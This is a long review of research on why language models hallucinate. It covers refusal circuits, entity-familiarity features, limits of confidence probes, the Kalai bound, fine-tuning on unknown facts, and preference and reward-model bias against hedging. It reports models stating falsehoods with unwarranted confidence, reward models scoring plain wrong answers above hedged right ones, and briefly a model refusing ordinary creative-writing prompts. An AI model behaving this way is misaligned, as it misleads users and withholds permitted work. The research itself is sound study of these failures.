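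These comparisons favour the probe, which is trained on many labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. The model has had no such training when someone asks how sure it is. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer. Researchers have to trace the computation or change it to find out whether it does.

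### A circuit that declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced such a decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that are each active on few inputs and often match a recognisable concept. They mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then checked the map by altering features in the real model.

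One of their prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the researchers ran the model as a plain text predictor, it completed a sentence about him with "Pickleball". When it ran as an assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The apology came about as follows:

1. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features. It seems to do so for any question, which makes declining the default.
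2. The unfamiliar name activated "unknown name" features, which strengthened the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but the "can't answer" group outweighed them.

With Michael Jordan, the name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The same mechanism can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated several of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these suppressed the default refusal. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined to answer.

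In the Karpathy case, the model acted on an internal signal that his name was familiar, but the question required knowing the title of one of his papers. A model that works this way should be most likely to guess about people and topics that it recognises but knows only partly.

The circuit only partly explains how models decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. Other models may also have a weaker default tendency to decline. In the AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5 declined far less often than Claude 4.5 Haiku.

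### Switching the features on and off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the activations for features that separated known from unknown names across all four types. One such feature activates on unknown names, including invented ones such as the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

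The researchers could then add a feature to the activations, or remove it, and see whether the model's behaviour changed. The table compares their results with those from Lindsey and colleagues and from a similar experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

| Model | Change | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Known answer" features strengthened | Michael Batkin's sport | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
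| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Known answer" features weakened | Michael Jordan's sport | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Michael Jordan's sport | Doesn't decline |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Known answer" features weakened | A paper by Karpathy | Eventually declines |
| Gemma 2 2B | "Unknown entity" feature strengthened | 100 questions on unknown names | Declines nearly all |
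| Gemma 2 2B | "Unknown entity" feature removed | The same 100 questions | Declines far fewer than normal |
| Gemma 2 2B | "Known entity" feature strengthened | The same 100 questions | Declines slightly fewer than normal |
| Gemma 3 27B | Confidence moved from lowest to highest setting | 500 multiple-choice questions | Share declined falls from 66.5% to 7.0% |

Most of these results show that the features can control whether a model declines, but some of the changes were very large. Ferrando and colleagues added a feature at about twice the strength of the activation, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong changes. The removal experiment is more convincing, because it shows that Gemma 2 2B relies on the feature in normal operation. The Gemma 3 result is less surprising, because the method partly guaranteed an effect on declining. Kumaran and colleagues derived their "confidence"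 setting by comparing questions on which the model leaned towards answering with ones on which it leaned towards declining.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features by studying the base model, but the same features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Gemma 2 had evidently learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones through text prediction, and later training connected that distinction to declining. The connection was incomplete, since the model still leaned towards "Yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

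### Familiarity and truth

A signal that tracks familiarity will miss errors about familiar things. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using two small open models and sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. The association that lets a model correctly say he studied there can also lead it to wrongly say he was born there.

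The researchers sorted wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as driven by an association with the name if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer. They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

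| Signal | Errors with no strong association | Errors driven by association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which use no information from inside the model, did almost as well as the probes on the first kind of error. The probes may therefore largely be detecting how often the subject appeared in the training text. The answer's probability did no better than chance on the second kind. Errors of the second kind were also more common for well-known subjects, and made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group. Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to decline to answer. It declined on 82% of new errors of the first kind, but a version trained on the second kind declined on only 33%.

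Some of this overlap results from the sorting method, which puts errors in the second group if they depend on the name, as correct answers do. And familiarity with the subject can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Their probe ranked different answers to the same question, so it must have detected something about the answer or its fit with the question. Internal states probably carry some information about truth, but less than the best probe scores suggest.

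### New subjects and firmly held errors

A probe may also fail on subjects missing from its training questions. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Training on a wider mix that still left out word problems raised the score on them to 0.75. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes a worse case, in which a probe trained on one popular test of truthfulness fell to about 50% accuracy, or chance, on some other tasks.

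Newer results suggest that the problem is partly that probes are trained on too narrow a range of questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes mostly failed to carry over between types of task but did carry over among three tests of factual recall. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, but one trained on an unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it ranked most of them backwards. A probe trained on all the types did well on every one. A developer could therefore build a fairly general warning signal if the training examples covered the subjects users ask about.

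More examples won't help where a wrong answer comes with the same internal certainty as a right one, which can happen even when a model is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that a model consistently got right, then put a short text in front of them, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy or by token probabilities. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), reports a share of 9% to 43%.

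If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it assigns the wrong answer a high probability, and repeated samples agree with one another. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't detect these errors. There is also little for a probe to detect if the model recalls the misconception the same way it recalls a fact. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend checking answers against outside sources as well as reading the model's internal state.

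## How training on text and example answers leads to guessing

A model can pick up misconceptions from its training text, but it would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by relating writing statements to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model that judges badly must also write errors, and its error rate in writing is roughly twice its error rate in judging. The next stage of training, on example answers, could teach the model to decline when it lacks a fact, but it often teaches the model to guess.

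### From judging statements to writing them

The proof concerns a base model and a set of plausible statements, some valid ($V$) and the rest errors ($E$). The training data is a sample of real text, which in the proof contains only valid statements. The model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

The same probabilities can serve to judge validity. Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the statements come from real text and half are errors picked at random. The model judges a statement valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. In its simplest form, the result is

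$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{err}$ | The probability that the base model writes an error |
| $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | The share of Is-It-Valid statements that the model misjudges |
| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | The number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong |
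| $\delta$ | A measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges valid and the share of real text they make up |

Both kinds of misclassification lead to errors in writing. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. If it classifies real text as invalid, that text falls below the threshold. A model with a small $\delta$ gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because real text and errors each make up half of the test.

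Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of a person whose birthday is missing from the training data, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. The only misclassified date is the real birthday, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

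Training a model to predict text tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues consider an adjustment that multiplies the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. They show that $\delta$ equals how steeply the training loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training pushes the model towards it.

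The bound also covers errors that don't involve a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and one likely reason is that such a model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the miscount to a model poorly suited to the task.

### Facts that appear only once

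For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the singleton rate gives the bound. This rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

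Suppose 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears only once. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. The model can only guess those dates, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors are about the missing people, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up.

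The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections lower the 20% to 18%. With a million examples they lower it to 8%, so the rule of thumb is accurate only with a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate by remembering every fact it has seen. A real model that forgets a birthday it saw once will do worse.

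Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They noted that it doesn't explain why models invent references to books and papers, since real books and papers are usually mentioned in the data more than once. The theory also defines truth only by the documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia makes an error whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

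Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the general relationship. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also worsened, so the theory doesn't require the two shares to match.

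Miao and Kearns also tested whether worse calibration can reduce errors, as the bound allows. They trained the language model T5-small on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%, apparently because the model favoured facts it had learned well. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased errors, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

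### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply to the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but its output would be a poor imitation of real text.

In the birthday example, suppose the model always replies "I don't know" about the missing person, and that this counts as a valid statement. Its error rate is then 0. Real text about the person gives a date, so the model puts all its probability on a reply that real text never contains, and $\delta$ is 1. The bound becomes $1 - 2/364 - 1$, which is slightly below zero and so consistent with an error rate of 0.

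Developers can therefore remove these errors by training the model to depart from the text it learned to imitate. Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading for the guessing that remains after later training, but models train on example answers before most of that grading, and those answers can also encourage guessing.

### What a model learns from an answer it didn't know

Example answers usually come from a person or a stronger model that knows the facts. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post from 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao explained what happens when a model imitates someone who knows more than it does. If $h$ is a fact that the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't, the model's best imitation of an answer $x$ is

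$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as if the guess were known to be true. The demonstrator had no reason to express doubt, so the example answers contain no expressions of doubt for the model to copy.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported on. The training question is "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer is "Solo". A model that already has this fact learns to state what it knows. If the film is missing from its pretraining data, the same correct answer teaches it something else:

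1. Before training, the model might give "I don't know" a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over 100 plausible titles. "Solo" then has a probability of 0.5%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.005 \approx 5.3$.
2. Training lowers the loss by making "Solo" more likely. The model could do this by memorising the title, which helps with this question alone.
3. It could also stop saying "I don't know" and give each title 1%. The loss falls to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, although the model has learned nothing about the film.
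4. The second change lowers the loss on every other example of this kind, so many examples push the model towards it. When a user later asks about another unfamiliar film, the model names a title.

The people who write example answers usually can't tell which facts a model has learned. According to Schulman, using a stronger model to write the examples doesn't solve this problem, since a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would also learn to make things up. Most of the example answers for Olmo 3 Think came from other models, so the concern applies to current practice.

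### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first measured what the model knew by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples. They called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions.

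The researchers then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts. They tested the copies on separate questions, so the copies had to rely on what they knew from pretraining. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did little harm because the copies hadn't yet learned most of them.

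After 50 passes over the training set, the model had learned all the unknown facts in it, and the more of them there were, the lower its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its best point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training set.

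Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the correct answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", an idea the training method R-Tuning uses too. The table shows the results as percentages of test questions, calculated from the published accuracies, for a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model.

| Label for unknown questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
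|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Best point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the best point, relabelling removed 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. The questions and the number of examples were the same, so the labels on the unknown half caused the change.

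### Unfamiliar examples set the default response

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns a single "blind guess" that works best across all the unfamiliar training examples, and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. When a model is trained on example answers, the blind guess is the mix of responses attached to those unfamiliar examples.

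The researchers checked this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C. The answers to familiar questions were evenly spread in both. On new unfamiliar questions, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of answers to unfamiliar questions in its training set, so the model trained on the B-and-C set tended to pick B or C whatever the right answer was.

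They then used open trivia questions, and measured how unfamiliar each question was by how many of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar.

The same default appeared under reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, so that answering improved the expected score only above 60% confidence, the model increasingly declined. Similarly, reward models tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, which could mislead an assistant trained on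 their scores.

### Guessing or forgetting

Later studies reproduced the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found, but one of them disputes its cause. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented people with four attributes each, such as university and year of birth. When every training example for one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A small set of entirely new examples lowered accuracy more than the same number of new examples mixed with familiar ones of the same type. The model's attention to the person's name had weakened, and adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed this.

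Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the original set-up on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the smaller Qwen model, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other well-known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the model was trained only on known facts.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned a habit of guessing or had forgotten old facts while storing new ones. They taught it the countries of invented places, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds trained the model to state facts it didn't have, so a general guessing habit should have reduced accuracy equally in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic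 names but by at most 4 for the random labels. Names between these two extremes caused intermediate drops.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way. Overwriting explains better than guessing why a model gets wrong what it used to know, although a model might also learn to guess only about names that look like those in its training examples. But the base model had reliably answered every test question, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when it has never known the answer. Kang and colleagues' results concern that case, and forgetting doesn't explain why a model's default response follows the labels on its unfamiliar training examples.

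### Whether examples of declining are simply too rare

Adding "I don't know" answers to the training examples can make a model decline more often, but this helps users only if those answers are attached to questions the model can't answer. Kang and colleagues tested this with a third trivia model, trained on as many "I don't know" labels as the one that learned to decline, but on randomly chosen questions. It did say "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A shortage of abstentions in the example answers therefore does not fully explain why models guess.

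Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran the converse test, keeping the abstentions fixed and changing the other answers. They split the answers in 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection, into single claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model Qwen 3 4B five questions, twice each, to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. It failed on about a fifth of these claims, which gives a rough idea of how often ordinary training data includes facts the model can't reliably recall.

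The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 examples of declining to answer and the same number of ordinary answers (1,777). The sets were meant to differ only in the share of known claims among the factual claims in the ordinary answers. The researchers asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia, in the rest |
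|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

In every case, about one example in seven showed the model declining, so a shortage of abstentions can't explain these differences. Abstentions probably teach a model when to decline only if its other examples contain things it knows. When those examples also contain claims it doesn't know, being unsure of the facts no longer separates the questions it should decline from the ones it should answer. The evidence comes from one small model. The answers with no known claims also contained somewhat fewer facts, but that is unlikely to explain the fall from 214 to 13.

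Models still seem to need examples of declining. Becker and colleagues also tested an existing filter that deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The resulting model declined only 3 biography requests, compared with 4 after ordinary training, although its claims were supported more often (45% against 36%). Their own method removes claims the model can't recall and turns an answer into a refusal when too little is left. The model trained this way declined 252 times, but it sometimes declined when it shouldn't have. On an unrelated instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

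A model that guesses after this stage may guess less after later training. Becker and colleagues gave the same biography task to the published versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from successive stages of training. The model declined 9 of the 500 requests after training on example answers, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning.

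## How preference training and the chat format raise confidence

Preference training made Olmo 3 decline more often, but the later stages of training usually make a model's confidence less accurate. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of that model, describes the base model as highly calibrated and says that post-training, meaning all training after text prediction, reduced its calibration.

OpenAI published two plots of GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave an answer option with how often options given that probability were right. In the base model the two matched almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

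### Six models before and after tuning

Models newer than GPT-4 show the same change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with its own chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's text, and once with the plain text prompt they gave the base model. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

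| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The researchers found that tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but roughly tripled average calibration error, from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template added another 1.1 percentage points of accuracy and 0.027 of calibration error. Most of the increase in error therefore comes from the training itself, but people nearly always use these models with the template, so they get both effects.

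### Answers in the assistant's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template matters because it marks whose answer the model is judging. To test this, they showed the tuned models a question with each of its four options as the answer, one at a time. Each answer appeared once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and once in the user's message. Each time, they asked how likely the answer was to be right.

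The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it came from the user. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, showed smaller differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% for answers from the user and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn.

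Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and note that it runs opposite to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. This inference is partly sound in ordinary use, since a tuned model's own choice on MMLU is right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for a random option. The researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, which made this cue misleading and probably exaggerated the effect.

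The set-up doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared on school mathematics problems without answer options. It averaged 10 to 20 points there, although it was small for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. When a user asks an assistant "Are you sure?", the model has to judge text in its own turn, so its reply is likely to sound more confident than if the same answer had come from someone else.

### Which stage of training does the damage

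The tuned models in that comparison had been through several stages of training, so the results can't show which stage raised the error. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version then trained further with direct preference optimization. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated, but the third was significantly miscalibrated.

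This is only one family of models, but a much larger set of results fits the pattern. In more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, while many of the tuned models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Text prediction pushes a model towards calibration, as in the proof by Kalai and colleagues, because correcting a mismatch between confidence and accuracy lowers the prediction loss. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument to the meaning of whole answers, provided the model can easily learn the correction. Training on example answers also pushes the model towards calibration because it uses the same loss.

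Rewarding a model for preferred answers does not push it to give each answer as often as raters prefer it. Suppose raters would prefer answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. The prediction loss is lowest if the model answers A in 70% of its attempts, but the expected reward is highest if it always answers A. Once it always answers A, its samples agree completely, and a measure based on agreement shows 100% confidence. If raters prefer the right answer, A is still right only 70% of the time.

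A model's wording and its probabilities can stop reflecting doubt at different stages of training. In John Schulman's example, training on answers about unfamiliar films teaches a model to name a title instead of saying "I don't know". The model still spreads its guesses over many titles, so you could tell it was guessing by sampling it repeatedly. Preference training can concentrate those guesses on one title, so that repeated sampling no longer exposes the guessing.

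### From comparisons to a reward

Reward maximisation can make a model overconfident even if raters have no bias about tone. A bias against hedges adds to the problem, because the reward model learns it from the raters' comparisons and the assistant then learns it from the reward model's scores. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the assistant, with the part that outputs words replaced by one that outputs a single score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for training it:

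$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first answer. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters tend to pick unhedged answers, the reward model lowers its loss by giving hedged answers lower scores.

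A small preference is enough. Suppose raters see pairs that differ only in a hedge and pick the plain version 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.55, which makes the gap $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. When developers train the assistant on these scores, they usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep it from moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible assistant is then

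$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the plain version over the hedged one by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If an assistant hedged half of its answers before training, then with $\beta = 1$ it hedges 45% of them afterward, the same rate at which raters chose hedged answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ it hedges 12%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it hedges 2%. As the penalty weakens, a slight preference among raters leads the assistant to stop hedging almost entirely.

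The effect on users is clearer when an assistant's hedges are informative. Suppose again that a model is right 70% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same score gap reduces these shares to 17% and 1.5%. The remaining hedges are still useful, since 83% of hedged answers are wrong. But most wrong answers now have no hedge, and the share of errors among unhedged answers rises from 16% to 27%.

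Leng and colleagues find the same bias in a model trained with direct preference optimization, which they treat as an implicit reward model.

### What raters prefer

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provided early evidence of this preference. In its experiments, people judged generated answers that varied in assertiveness. They preferred the more assertive ones, and an answer's assertiveness also affected the errors they marked in it. Asking raters to look for errors therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of tone. The study also found preliminary evidence that preference training makes answers disproportionately more assertive. It suggests that trained and paid raters, or several raters per answer, might reduce the problem.

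A rater who can't check a claim must judge it mostly by how it is written. If raters approve wrong answers because they sound confident, training makes such answers more common, and approval can rise without any gain in accuracy.

Results from the data that developers actually used are more mixed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while phrases of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. These raters favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatically confident ones, and hedges did worst.

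The bias against hedging is small. About 53% of the texts with a hedge were rejected, compared with the 50% expected without bias, since each comparison contributes one chosen and one rejected text. Hedged texts may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to tone, such as being about harder questions.

A reward model trained on this data had a much larger bias. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies built on common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. This shows that a reward model can have a strong bias even when the bias in its training data is weak, but it isn't a clean measure of amplification, because a hedge may be more out of place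 in a one-line answer about a capital than in the longer texts that raters compared.

The models' wording also became more confident. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while text-davinci-003, the version with preference training, did the opposite.

### Reward models since 2024

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models also favour answers with high confidence scores. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than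 they did without the scores.

Later reward models are still biased against hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on questions from four test sets. A sensible reward model would rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

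The table's first column of figures shows the average drop in accuracy across all four test sets when the right answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't. The other two columns show percentages of comparisons on MMLU.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 46 | 38 |
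| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 31 | 3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 56 | 6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 57 | 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46 | 2 |

The average loss is 22.6 points. The top-ranked model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time on MMLU and nearly three-quarters of the time on school mathematics. When both answers were wrong, it almost always scored the plain one higher. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to drop the hedge where it would help the user. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on a set of trivia questions.

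DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined, has the smallest penalty for hedges. The four newer models rank answers much better in general, but they penalise hedges two to three times as heavily.

Reward models' penalty on hedging seems to mask a usable judgement about correctness. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right MMLU answer above the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the answer as right. After the removal, it did so 65% of the time when it could identify the answer as right and 34% when it couldn't. Its average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

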